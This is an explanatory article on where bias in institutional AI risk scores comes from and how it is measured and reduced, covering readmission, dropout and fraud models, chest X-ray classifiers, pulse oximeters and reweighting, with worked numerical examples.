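# Bias in AI tools used by hospitals, schools and public agencies: where it comes from and how it is reduced

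## How institutions use AI scores, and how bias in them is measured

Hospitals, schools and public agencies rarely have enough staff to give everyone the same attention, and many use software to decide who gets it first. The software gives each patient, student or claimant a risk score, an estimate of how likely some outcome is, such as a return to hospital or a fraudulent claim. Staff then act on the high scores. Most US hospitals now have such tools built into their electronic patient records. The models behind them are mostly much simpler than a chatbot and turn a set of facts about a person into one number.

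In the everyday sense, a tool is biased when its mistakes fall more often, or more harmfully, on one group of people than on another. There are several reasonable ways to count mistakes, and the same tool can be fair by one measure and unfair by another.

### From past records to a decision

US hospitals, for example, have a financial reason to predict readmissions, because the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency has penalised hospitals with too many of them since 2012. To build a model for this, a developer takes records of past hospital stays and labels each one according to whether the patient had an unplanned readmission within 30 days. The label is the recorded outcome that the model has to predict. Training adjusts the model until its predictions, based on facts known at discharge such as age, diagnoses and length of stay, match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model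 can then score patients whose outcomes are not yet known.

The hospital also needs a threshold, the score above which it flags a patient. For LACE, a simple points score that many hospitals use, the threshold is 10 points. Staff who see the flag can plan the discharge more carefully and arrange follow-up care. In *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024) report more than 350 published models for predicting 30-day readmission.

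A public college in Ontario uses an early-warning system to predict which students will not finish their programme. The system runs on a vendor's platform, and the college's own staff can see little of how it works, so McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, built a stand-in for it from 168,550 student records. Their model uses 46 facts available at enrolment, including high-school grades, age, gender and part of the postcode. It is trained on the college's administrative label, which records only whether a student completed the programme in the permitted time. Students who failed, ran out of money or transferred elsewhere are therefore all labelled the same way.

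An adviser acts on the flag. McConvey and colleagues describe a composite adviser, based on earlier fieldwork, who starts the autumn term with forty flagged students and a month to work through the list. One of them is managing well but was flagged because of her postcode and funding source. Another student, from abroad, is struggling with coursework in his third language but was not flagged, because most international students in the past records finished their studies.

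The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. New claimants can request an advance to support them until their first payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's public record of the tool, the model is trained on the outcomes of earlier advances and estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them without seeing the score or knowing that the model sent the case. The department also mixes in control cases to guard against the employee's bias. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, staff rejected only around 7,000 flagged requests in three years, while the department made 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. France's family-benefit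 offices, the Caf, also use a risk score to help choose which files inspectors check.

An institution can set its threshold at a level of risk that seems to warrant action. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026) proposes that tutors contact every student whose chance of dropping out exceeds 30% at the end of week four. More often, the threshold depends on how many people the staff can help. An HIV clinic that can offer extra support to 10% of its patients will flag the 10% with the highest scores, whatever those scores are. In the Ontario data, the thresholds flag between 8% and 25% of students, depending on the group, which is about as many as the advisers can handle. Institutions sometimes don't specify what staff should do with the scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recounts that Wisconsin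 gave its schools dropout scores for about a decade without guidelines on how to act on them.

### Flags that help and flags that burden

A false positive, or false alarm, occurs when a tool flags someone who will not have the outcome. A false negative, or miss, occurs when it fails to flag someone who will. The harm from either error depends on what the institution does when someone is flagged.

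*Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) builds this distinction into a free toolkit for auditing models. For assistive flags, such as those that bring housing support to a person at risk of homelessness, the toolkit directs users to misses, on the reasoning that help does no harm to a person who turns out not to need it. For punitive flags, such as those that send a housing inspector who may impose fines, it directs users to false alarms. The developers added this guidance after data scientists and officials who tried the toolkit before its release complained that it offered many measures but no advice on which one fitted their problem.

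Other researchers make a similar distinction. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) distinguishes allocating benefits from denying bail. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) contrast health care, where a missed case can be fatal, with criminal justice.

By this reasoning, a readmission flag helps patients, so the main concern is the patient who goes home without extra care and returns within two weeks. The British fraud flag burdens honest claimants because an official reviews their files and, at the median, they wait one day longer for their money, though a wrongful refusal would be worse.

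Many flags are a mix of both, though. The student who was managing well may take her adviser's call to mean that she does not belong at the college, and her appointment takes a slot that someone else needed. Saleiro and colleagues also audited a model that selects police officers for training or counselling before something goes wrong, and checked it for both kinds of error.

### An invented tool and two groups

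In an invented example, an institution scores 2,000 people, 1,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. The outcome will happen to 300 people in A and 100 in B. Those shares, 30% and 10%, are the groups' base rates. The score has only three possible values.

| Score | People in A | With the outcome | People in B | With the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 300 | 180 | 100 | 60 |
| 20% | 600 | 120 | 200 | 40 |
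| 0% | 100 | 0 | 700 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 100 |

In the top row, 180 of 300 people in A and 60 of 100 in B have the outcome. Both rates are 60%, which matches the score. The rates also match the score in the 20% row (120 of 600 in A and 40 of 200 in B) and in the bottom row. This property is called calibration. It means that a given score corresponds to about the same rate of the outcome in every group, so about 20% of people with a score of 20% have the outcome, whichever group they are in.

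Suppose the institution flags everyone in the 60% band and nobody else. In A it flags 300 people, 120 of them wrongly, and misses the 120 people with the outcome who are in the 20% band. In B it flags 100, 40 of them wrongly, and misses 40.

| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Flagged people, out of everyone | 300 / 1,000 = 30% | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
| Precision | People with the outcome, out of those flagged | 180 / 300 = 60% | 60 / 100 = 60% |
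| False discovery rate | People without the outcome, out of those flagged | 120 / 300 = 40% | 40 / 100 = 40% |
| False negative rate | Missed people, out of those with the outcome | 120 / 300 = 40% | 40 / 100 = 40% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people, out of those without the outcome | 120 / 700 = 17.1% | 40 / 900 = 4.4% |

(The number 300 does double duty in A's column. The institution flags 300 people in A, and 300 people in A have the outcome, but only 180 people belong to both sets.)

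The common standards of fairness each demand equality on some part of this table. Demographic parity requires equal flag rates, and the tool fails it by 20 percentage points. Equal opportunity requires equal false negative rates, and the tool meets it exactly. Equalized odds requires equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates together, so the tool fails that one. It passes on calibration and on precision. Ionescu and colleagues write such standards as subtractions, where zero means parity:

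- Demographic parity: P(flagged | A) − P(flagged | B) = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20
- Equal opportunity: P(not flagged | outcome, A) − P(not flagged | outcome, B) = 0.40 − 0.40 = 0

Whether the tool looks biased depends on what the flag is used for. If flagged people get a visit from a nurse, the tool looks even-handed, because people who need the visit miss out equally often in both groups. If flagged people are investigated for fraud, the same tool looks biased, because innocent people in group A are almost four times as likely to be investigated as innocent people in group B.

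One could also argue that the gap in false alarms is not a fault. The tool treats a score of 60% the same way in both groups, and A has more people at that score because the outcome is more common there. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) takes roughly this position. It holds that unequal false positive rates are not in themselves unfair, and it would reserve the word "bias" for miscalibrated scores or badly chosen thresholds. By that definition, the score in the invented example is unbiased, and only the institution's choice of threshold is open to dispute.

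Moving the threshold for everyone does not remove the disagreement. If the institution also flags the 20% band, it misses nobody in either group, and precision falls to one third in both. But it now flags 900 people in A and 300 in B, and the false positive rates become 85.7% (600 of 700) and 22.2% (200 of 900). The gap between those rates grows from about 13 percentage points to more than 63, and staff have three times as many cases. When base rates differ, a calibrated score provably cannot, in general, give both groups the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

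When a flag brings people help, its misses can be measured in more than one way. Saleiro and colleagues had to choose a measure for a US city that had 150 places on a programme to keep people out of jail and about 400,000 candidates. Roughly 4.4% of the candidates, some 17,600 people, were likely to be back in the system within six months, so even a flawless list of 150 would miss more than 99% of them. The false negative rate would be near 100% in every group, making it of little use for comparing groups. They instead used the false omission rate, the share of unflagged people who end up back in the system, which was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people.

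By that measure, the invented tool no longer looks even-handed when it is used to offer a nurse's visit. Of the 700 people in A whom the institution does not flag, 120 (17.1%) have the outcome, compared with 40 of 900 (4.4%) in B. An unflagged person in A is therefore nearly four times as likely to have needed the visit as one in B. (These rates match the false positive rates only because the institution flags exactly as many people in each group as have the outcome.)

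All of these are group measures. Others measure whether two similar people get similar scores, whatever group they belong to. These have been little used in medicine. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of remedies for bias, all published by November 2022, and all of them relied on group measures.

### The same measures on real tools

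The British fraud model resembles the invented case. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering the year to March 2025, compared groups by flag rate and by precision, the share of flags that were correct. The model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and its precision for them was 0.97 times that for UK nationals. The department treats any ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 as too small a difference to be notable, so it counts the two groups as equal on precision.

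DWP published no error rates by group, but the rates at which honest claimants were flagged can be roughly compared. Precision, the share of flags that were correct, was equal for UK and non-UK nationals, and non-UK nationals were flagged 2.27 times as often. If fraud is rare in both groups, an honest non-UK national was therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged as an honest UK national. DWP reported "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it, partly because of this gap and partly because of a gap by age. Claimants aged 55 to 65 were flagged 2.8 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and those flags were right only 0.58 times as often. The department counts a flag as correct when an employee refuses the advance, so a wrongful refusal raises the measured precision.

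The Ontario stand-in shows the opposite kind of harm. After calibration it flagged about 24% of domestic students and 8% of international ones. It missed 56% of the international students who went on not to finish, against 44% of the domestic students. For a tool whose purpose is to offer support, that is the gap that matters, and it falls on the group with the better record. (In the paper's own tables "positive" means predicted success, so what McConvey and colleagues call a false positive is a missed student.)

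Error rates can be misleading about which group a tool disadvantages. When Wang and colleagues applied LACE to hospital discharges in Florida, it missed 71% of readmissions among white patients and 60% among Black patients. Its false positive rate was 12% for white patients and 18% for Black patients. The researchers doubted that white patients were worse off, as the rule of thumb would suggest when flagged patients get help, because Black patients in the data had more chronic illness, longer stays and more readmissions. Some Black patients counted as false positives may have needed to return but did not, because they put off care or had trouble getting it.

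If that explanation is right (the study could not test it directly), a hospital that cut back follow-up for the group with more "false alarms" would be reducing care for its sicker patients. All the error rates in the tables above are calculated as if the recorded outcomes were correct, so if the records are wrong more often for one group than for another, the measure of bias will also be wrong.

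### Where a remedy can act

An institution or developer can act to reduce bias before, during or after training. Before training, the developer can correct the records, choose a different label, or reweight the records so that some have more influence than others. During training, the developer can add a constraint or penalty that discourages unequal treatment of groups as well as inaccuracy. After training, the institution can recalibrate the scores or set a different threshold for each group. Gadhoumi and colleagues count the choice of label and input variables as a separate design stage. Of their 35 studies, 21 intervened at that stage, 10 in the data, 9 during training and 8 on the output. None of the 35 tested its remedy in live clinical use. A buyer has fewer options, because vendors' contracts, as McConvey and colleagues describe them, generally bar the college from changing the model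 and let it adjust only the output.

Researchers disagree about which of these measures an institution should equalize, and so about where to intervene. Those who distrust the records want to correct them or predict something else. Others mostly accept the labels and debate whether error rates should be the same for everyone or whether a given score should mean the same thing for everyone. A few would prefer that some decisions be made without a score.

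## Where the bias comes from: records, labels, models and conditions of use

A gap in error rates can come from almost any step in building or using a tool, and a remedy for one cause often does nothing for another. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) lists six causes by stage: design, data collection, validation and use. *AI-driven healthcare* (Chinta, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts both causes and remedies into those before, during and after training. Both papers roughly follow the order in which developers build a tool, starting with the people whose records they use.

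### Who is in the records

Training reduces a model's total error over all its records. Suppose 900 of 1,000 records come from one group and 100 from another. A change that fixes 20 errors in the larger group and causes 10 in the smaller one counts as an improvement, although the smaller group's error rate rises by 10 percentage points and the larger group's falls by only about 2. The model also has fewer examples from which to learn patterns specific to the smaller group.

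Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained models to recognise 14 diseases on chest X-rays, keeping the number of images fixed and varying the share that came from women. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random image with the disease than to one without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Models trained on one sex did worse on the other. Even with a 25/75 split, the sex in the minority got significantly worse results than it did from a balanced model. The balanced model did about as well on each sex as a model trained on that sex alone, so balancing the images did not worsen results for the majority.

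A later study, *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023), repeated the comparison with one X-ray per patient, because some patients had as many as 184. In one public collection, models were better at spotting a collapsed lung in men even when they had trained only on women. In another collection, the trend reversed. Breast tissue can obscure the lungs, so the researchers cropped out the bottom two fifths of every image, but the gaps remained. Whichever collection a model had trained on, it showed large gaps for collapsed lung only when tested on the first.

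That suggests a cause in the test records. One possible cause is the labels, which came from software that reads radiologists' reports. Such software can take "no change from previous" to mean the patient is healthy, and Weng and colleagues found signs that many of the "no finding" labels were wrong.

The latest follow-up, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), is much larger and also covers race. It compared 117 chest X-ray models at two US hospitals. Within each hospital, no model had a significant racial gap in AUC. But with the same threshold for everyone, false positive rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gaps were 12 and 6 percentage points, respectively.

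The researchers also trained their own image encoders, the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers. Models built on encoders trained with equal numbers of images from each racial group had a median false-positive gap of 9.6 points, compared with 8.9 for the usual mix and 9.3 for an encoder with random, untrained settings. This is strong evidence that the encoder's training data did not cause the gap, but weaker evidence against balancing in general, because the final classifier added to each encoder still learned from the unbalanced images. The groups were also small. At the first hospital, the median racial gap in AUC was 0.06, which was not statistically significant.

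For age, a shortage of examples looks like a better explanation. According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), models did best on patients aged 40 to 64 in all three collections that record age, and worse on the younger and older patients whom the training data under-represent. Lotfinia and colleagues also found significant within-hospital AUC gaps by age in 64 of their 117 models. Neither result rules out that X-rays of the very young or very old are harder to read.

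### What the records leave out

A group can be well represented in the data and still have incomplete records. A family that can't easily take time off work sees the doctor less often, and each missed visit leaves blanks in the child's file. Developers often fill these blanks with the average value. If nobody recorded that a child's asthma is severe, the tool then gives her a score close to the average child's and fails to identify her as a severe case.

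*Assessing socioeconomic bias in machine learning algorithms in health care* (2022) examined models that predict asthma attacks in children, ranking families by an index based on their housing. For children in the lowest quarter, the balanced error rate, which gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, was 1.35 times the rate for everyone else. Asthma severity was missing for 41% of poorer children and 24% of better-off ones, but the study did not show that filling in the missing data would reduce the errors. The sample was also small and came from a single site.

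Later studies don't all agree. *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) reports that dementia models had higher balanced error for poorer patients, with one exception among the models and cohorts tested. The researchers point to the small number of poorer patients in their data, so it is hard to tell whether the higher error comes from too few patients or too few entries in each patient's record. *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* (2024) reports the opposite in models of childhood obesity, which did slightly better for Black patients and for those on Medicaid, US public insurance for people on low incomes. Perhaps thin records matter less there, since a child's height and weight are recorded at almost any visit.

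### Instruments that misread some people

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and shines red and infrared light through it. Blood absorbs the two colours differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, and the device converts the ratio between them into an oxygen percentage. Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, link the resulting error to light sources that emit a spread of wavelengths, and propose single-wavelength sources to reduce it.

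In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five oximeter models that the English health service had given to covid patients for use at home. They compared 11,018 readings from 903 intensive-care patients against blood samples, and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of guessing it from ethnicity. On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on darker skin than on lighter skin.

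Even a small error near a threshold changes many decisions, and the home scheme told patients to seek help at 94% or below. When the blood sample showed 92% or less, the devices still read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases on darker skin and 1.2% to 26.9% on lighter skin, depending on the device. False positives were less common on darker skin. *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (2021), which covers 87,971 patients, reports that rates of low oxygen missed by oximeters differ by race and ethnicity, and that missed low oxygen is associated with higher mortality.

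A model that uses these readings to predict which patients will deteriorate also takes in their measurement error. If the label depends on the same readings, for example by recording whether oxygen fell below some level, an audit won't reveal the problem, because a patient whom the oximeter misread will count as healthy and correctly scored as low risk.

Schools have a similar problem with software that scores children's oral reading. The software converts speech to text, compares it with the page and counts the mismatches. If its developers trained it on little speech in a child's accent or dialect, it may transcribe the wrong word and count a difference in pronunciation as a reading error. Software that favours the word on the page when it transcribes can instead miss real errors.

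New Mexico adopted such a test, Amira, in 2025. It flagged 16.7% of first graders for signs of dyslexia, compared with 45% under the previous computer test, according to *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* (Casap, 2026), an opinion piece by a former Google executive who favours the tool. Casap says the old test often mislabelled children whose first language was not English, but concedes that speech recognition sometimes fails on accents missing from its training data.

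These are flag rates, and Casap gives no error rates for any group, so the drop could mean fewer false alarms, more misses, or both. Casap notes that the new rate is in line with national estimates, but an overall rate can match those estimates even if the tool flags too many people in one group and too few in another. Checking for this would require having people score the same recordings and comparing their results with the tool's for each accent and dialect.

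### Outcomes that nobody checked

A hospital knows a patient has a disease only if someone tests for it. Developers who build training data from hospital records often label everyone without a diagnosis as healthy, including people who were never tested. This problem is called selective labels. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* that a negative label may then record "absence of testing rather than absence of disease".

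Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 with a disease. Doctors test 80 of the sick people in one group and 50 in the other. The records then show disease rates of 8% and 5%, although the true rate in both groups is 10%. A model trained on these records will tend to give the second group lower scores. The model can still pass a calibration check, because the check uses the same records.

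In the asthma study, 12% of the poorer children had undiagnosed asthma although they met the criteria for it, compared with 9.8% of the others, a modest gap. Testing is unequal for other conditions too. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems* (2026), a review, cites several studies in which patients from racial and ethnic minorities were less likely to receive diagnostic scans. In another study it cites, non-White patients were less likely to follow up after a scan happened to show a nodule in the lung.

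Fraud labels are selective in the same way. A benefit claim is judged fraudulent or legitimate only if an official investigates it, and past officials may have scrutinized some groups more than others.

### Labels that stand for something else

A complete and accurate label can also measure the wrong thing. As Wang, Landers and colleagues point out, a readmission shows that a patient used a hospital again, which depends on insurance and access to care as well as on illness. The best-known case is a US algorithm that used future health-care costs as a proxy for illness and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom less money had been spent. Adebamowo and colleagues argue that adjusting the model afterwards cannot correct this kind of mistake, because the mistake is in what the model was built to predict.

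### Inputs that stand in for race or sex

Even when developers delete race or sex from a model's inputs to keep them from affecting its predictions, other inputs carry much of the same information. A postcode can stand in for race, and a long list of past appointments for good insurance. Wang, Landers and colleagues cite a model that predicted strokes partly from colon-cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These have little to do with strokes, but they identify people who see doctors often. Such a model could underestimate stroke risk in people who rarely get care.

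Images and vital signs carry this information too. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that a simple classifier could predict race, which radiologists can't tell from a chest X-ray, with an AUC of 0.77, and sex with 0.93, from the numbers that an X-ray model computes internally. In *Bias in vital signs?* (2025), researchers predicted ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen level. The AUC was 0.72 when the oxygen level came from a pulse oximeter and 0.60 when it came from a line in the artery, so the oximeter's error is a clue to the patient's ethnicity.

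A model doesn't necessarily use race just because someone can extract race from it, and deleting the attribute doesn't necessarily change the errors. Lotfinia and colleagues trained some of their encoders on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. They removed mentions of race, sex and age from one set of reports and added a sentence stating all three to another. The median racial gap in false positive rates was 9.2 points with the mentions removed and 10.2 points with the sentence added.

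### What changes when the tool is in use

A model can also be used on people unlike those it was trained on. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025) pools earlier studies, finds that AUC is 0.07 lower on darker skin, and attributes the gap to unbalanced training data. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, think a mismatch in diseases matters more. Many skin models are trained on pictures of possible cancers, while patients in primary care often have eczema, ringworm or scabies.

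Kunwor and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers averaged over the categories. A model trained on cancer images scored 0.62 on familiar images and 0.21 on a collection made up mostly of other conditions. Guessing among the seven categories would score about 0.14. When they held the mix of diseases roughly fixed, the gap between skin tones ranged from 0.10 to 0.18 across four models. The gap didn't consistently favour lighter skin, and the cancer model did worst on the lightest group.

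The comparison is rough because the two tests used different tasks and the skin-tone test had only 55 to 77 images per group. Still, the distinction matters to a clinic whose darker-skinned patients mostly have conditions that were not in the model's training data. The clinic would record a gap by skin tone, but training the model on more pictures of melanoma on dark skin would not close it.

Bias in simpler tools also varies by location. In the 2024 study of readmission models, Wang and colleagues found that racial gaps in error rates were generally larger in Florida than in Maryland, especially for missed readmissions.

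The threshold can cause a gap between groups even if the model ranks people equally well in each one. Lotfinia and colleagues set each model's threshold to catch 80% of positive cases in a mixed validation set. Among patients under 40 at one hospital, the models then caught a median of 50% of cases in Hispanic or Latino patients and 70% in White patients. False positive rates were 13% and 28%, respectively. Hispanic or Latino patients had lower scores overall, so the shared threshold was stricter for them. If an institution later moves the threshold, the gap can change again, as in the invented example.

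Bias can also come from the people who act on a score. Wang, Landers and colleagues describe an experiment in which judges read invented criminal cases, some with a risk score and some without. Without the score, the probability of jail was 59.5% for affluent defendants and 45.8% for relatively poor ones. With the score, it fell to 44.4% for affluent defendants and rose to 61.2% for relatively poor ones. A nurse or college adviser might not behave like a judge, but the experiment shows that auditing only the scores can miss a large part of the harm.

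Decisions can also affect the data used to train the next model. Suppose two groups of 1,000 claimants each include 50 who commit fraud. In the first year, officials check 120 randomly chosen claimants in group A and 80 in group B, and find 6 and 4 frauds. If the office labels every unchecked claimant as honest, its records show fraud rates of 0.6% in A and 0.4% in B. A model with no other useful information gives A the higher score. The next year, officials make all 200 checks in A and find 10 frauds, while B has none on record. The records now seem to justify concentrating on A, even though both groups have the same fraud rate.

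Labelling only the checked claims would have avoided the first mistake, because 6 of 120 and 4 of 80 are both 5%. But by the second year there are no new checked claims in B to learn from, so the office would need to keep checking some unflagged claims at random. The control cases that DWP mixes in with its flagged requests could serve this purpose if the department selects them at random and trains on the results. It is much less clear how large such loops are in practice. Adebamowo and colleagues say that reviews should consider them but give no measured case.

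### Which remedies can reach which source

Most remedies work with the records and scores an institution already has. They can change how much weight a record gets or what score is used as the threshold for a decision, but they can't supply a test result that nobody collected.

| Source of bias | Remedies that can reach it | Remedies that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Too few records from a group | Collecting more; reweighting, if there are enough records to learn from | Threshold adjustment, which leaves the ranking within the group as poor as before |
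| Missing entries | Completing the records; asking patients directly | Reweighting, which gives more influence to records that are still blank |
| Faulty measurement | Better instruments; correction against a trusted measurement | Equalizing error rates, if the label depends on the same instrument |
| Selective labels | Testing or investigating a random sample; accounting for who was tested | Recalibration, training constraints or group thresholds fitted to the recorded labels |
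| A label that stands for something else | Choosing a different label | Any adjustment that keeps the old label as its target |
| Inputs that act as proxies | Removing or replacing the inputs; training constraints | Deleting only race or sex |
| A different population | Retraining or recalibrating on local records | Relying on a fairness check from the original site |
| A threshold that suits one group better | Threshold adjustment | Balancing only the encoder's training images, in the chest X-ray tests |
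| Uneven responses by staff | Guidance for staff; audits of what they do with flags | Changing the model alone |
| Feedback from earlier decisions | Random checks of unflagged people; records of who was checked | Retraining only on flagged cases |

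## The view that the data should be repaired: audits and reweighting

Many researchers would rather repair the training records than adjust the scores of a model built on them. If a group has too few records, or doctors did not record its members' illnesses, the fault lies in the data, and adjusting the scores does not correct it. Developers repair the data before training begins, so the method also works with almost any kind of model. They need to know people's race to make the repair, but the finished tool doesn't have to use race as an input.

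*Preparing for the bedside* (Liu, Joly and colleagues, 2024) describes how an American health system reviewed a model for predicting postpartum depression before using it. The reviewers doubted that clinicians could interpret race, or act on it, if the tool listed it among a patient's main risk factors.

Sasseville, Ouellet and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models*, reviewed 17 studies and also favoured early repair. Changing the labels, reweighting the records and extracting missing facts from doctors' notes showed the most promise. One study instead recalibrated scores by group and tried to equalize error rates, but the gaps in error rates grew. However, the studies differed widely in method, and the reweighting result came from a single study of postpartum depression.

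### What a data audit checks

Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, propose a sequence of checks on hospital records. The first compares each group's share of the records with its share of the people the tool will serve. If a group makes up 10% of the records and 20% of the patients, the developer can give each of that group's records a weight of 2. The census or survey used to estimate the group's share of patients may be out of date or describe another region, so the auditor has to check that source too.

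The auditor also counts how often each field is blank, and distinguishes "this hospital does not collect income" from "this patient has no income". Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An flagged any record with at least a quarter of its fields blank, and any patient with more earlier visits than 99% of the others. A flag only marks a record as unusual, and they kept all the flagged records.

Labels are harder to audit because the auditor needs a better measurement to compare them with, such as fresh expert readings of a sample of X-rays. The auditor looks for proxies by measuring how closely each input tracks race or sex. Hospitals also change how they code illnesses and whom they treat, so the auditor compares one year's records with the next. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An could not check for changes over time in their main dataset, which gave neither the year nor the hospital. They also did not screen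 out proxies, because the planned cut-offs were unavailable.

### Testing a dataset with about 1,000 records

An audit can find that two groups differ without showing whether more data would help. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) introduces AEquity, a test designed to answer that question early, from a small sample.

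AEquity uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses each record into a few numbers and then rebuilds the record from them. The researchers train it on larger and larger samples from one group and plot how its error falls. They use the shape of that curve to estimate how many records a model needs to learn the group's pattern for a given label. They express the estimate as an exponent of 2, so a value of 7 means 128 records. A higher value means the group is harder to learn.

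The developer then compares the values for the two groups, and for both groups combined:

- If the groups' values differ a lot for the same label, the label may mean different things in each group. The developer should look for a label with a smaller difference.
- If combining the groups does not raise the value, the likely problem is that one group has too few records, and collecting equal numbers from both should help.
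- If combining them does raise it, the disadvantaged group is probably more varied, and the developer should collect more records from that group in particular.

Gulamali and colleagues tried this test on the US data behind the cost algorithm, using 1,024 patients, half Black and half White. Among patients classed as high-risk by predicted total cost, the values for the two races differed by 0.47, meaning one group needed about 1.4 times as many records as the other. When the researchers defined high risk by the number of active chronic conditions instead, the difference was no longer significant. They could therefore identify the better label using 3% of the data, although they already knew which label was biased.

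For chest X-rays, the researchers used 1,024 images to decide which 30,000 to train on. The AUC gap between White and Black patients shrank for all nine findings, by between 29% and 96.5%. For atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air, AUC rose for both groups, from 0.64 to 0.69 for Black patients and from 0.69 to 0.70 for White patients. For consolidation, in which fluid fills part of the lung, the gap shrank by 29%, but AUC fell for both groups, from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients and from 0.67 to 0.63 for White patients.

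The gains were also less consistent when the model was larger and more accurate. For four of the nine findings, the test selected the ordinary mix of patients, so nothing changed. For collapsed lung, which had the widest gap, AUC for Black patients fell from 0.744 to 0.737, a change well within the margin of error. For pneumonia, it rose from 0.771 to 0.784.

AEquity can't identify why a group is harder for a model to learn. Patients in the group may reach hospital with more advanced disease because they have trouble getting care, but AEquity can confirm that only if the data include information about access. Its usual recommendation is also to collect more data, which costs money and depends on the cooperation of people who may distrust the institution asking for it.

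### How reweighting works

Reweighting needs no new records. The developer makes some of the existing ones count for more, using a formula from the computer scientists Kamiran and Calders:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

Each record's weight is the share of people who would have its combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the share who actually have it. Combinations that are rarer than expected get weights above 1, and those that are more common get weights below 1. Training multiplies the model's error on each record by that record's weight, so a weight of 2 has the same effect as including the record twice. Amsterdam used reweighting on a model that selected welfare applications for investigation.

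In the invented example, half of the 2,000 people are in each group and 20% of them have the outcome.

| People | Number | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the outcome | 300 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% | 15% | 0.67 | 200 |
| A, without it | 700 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% | 35% | 1.14 | 800 |
| B, with the outcome | 100 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% | 5% | 2.00 | 200 |
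| B, without it | 900 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% | 45% | 0.89 | 800 |

The base rates were 30% and 10%. In the weighted data, both are 20%, and no label has changed.

The scores do change. Of the 300 people in A who used to score 60%, 180 have the outcome and 120 do not. Their weighted numbers are 120 and 137, so a model that fits the weighted data gives them a score of 47%. The same calculation for the other bands gives these scores:

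| Original score | New score in A | New score in B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 47% | 77% |
| 20% | 13% | 36% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose the institution flags everyone who scores above 30%. Before reweighting, it flagged 300 people in A and 100 in B, and missed 40% of the people with the outcome in each group. After reweighting, it flags 300 in each group, and still misses 40% of the people with the outcome in A but none in B. The tool now meets demographic parity but no longer meets equal opportunity. With a threshold of 50%, it would flag nobody in A. That result is so extreme because there are only three possible scores.

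A developer who wanted equal error rates would get this result too, because the formula contains only group sizes and labels. The new scores are also no longer calibrated. People in A who now score 47% still have a 60% chance of the outcome.

These figures assume that the model's inputs show whether a person is in group A or B. If the inputs showed only which of the three original bands a person was in, the new scores would be about 58% and 19% for everyone, hardly different from before. Most real models fall somewhere in between, because other inputs partly reveal the group. This weakens the argument that race need not be an input, because reweighting changes scores less when the inputs reveal less about a person's group.

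Xi and Yu (2025), in *FairReweighing*, take a more favourable view. They reject demographic parity as a goal because even a perfect predictor would fail it wherever base rates differ. Yet they recommend reweighting, and prove that it can produce equalized odds in the training data under an independence assumption. (They also extend the method to outcomes that are amounts, such as an insurance premium.)

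The result makes sense if people with the same outcome have the same mix of other characteristics, whichever group they are in. Group membership then helps the model predict only because base rates differ, and the weights remove that difference. In the invented example, the mix differs among people without the outcome, since 78% of those in B originally scored 0%, compared with 14% in A. Real groups often differ in similar ways, so a developer can't assume equal error rates.

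### Narrower gaps and more misses

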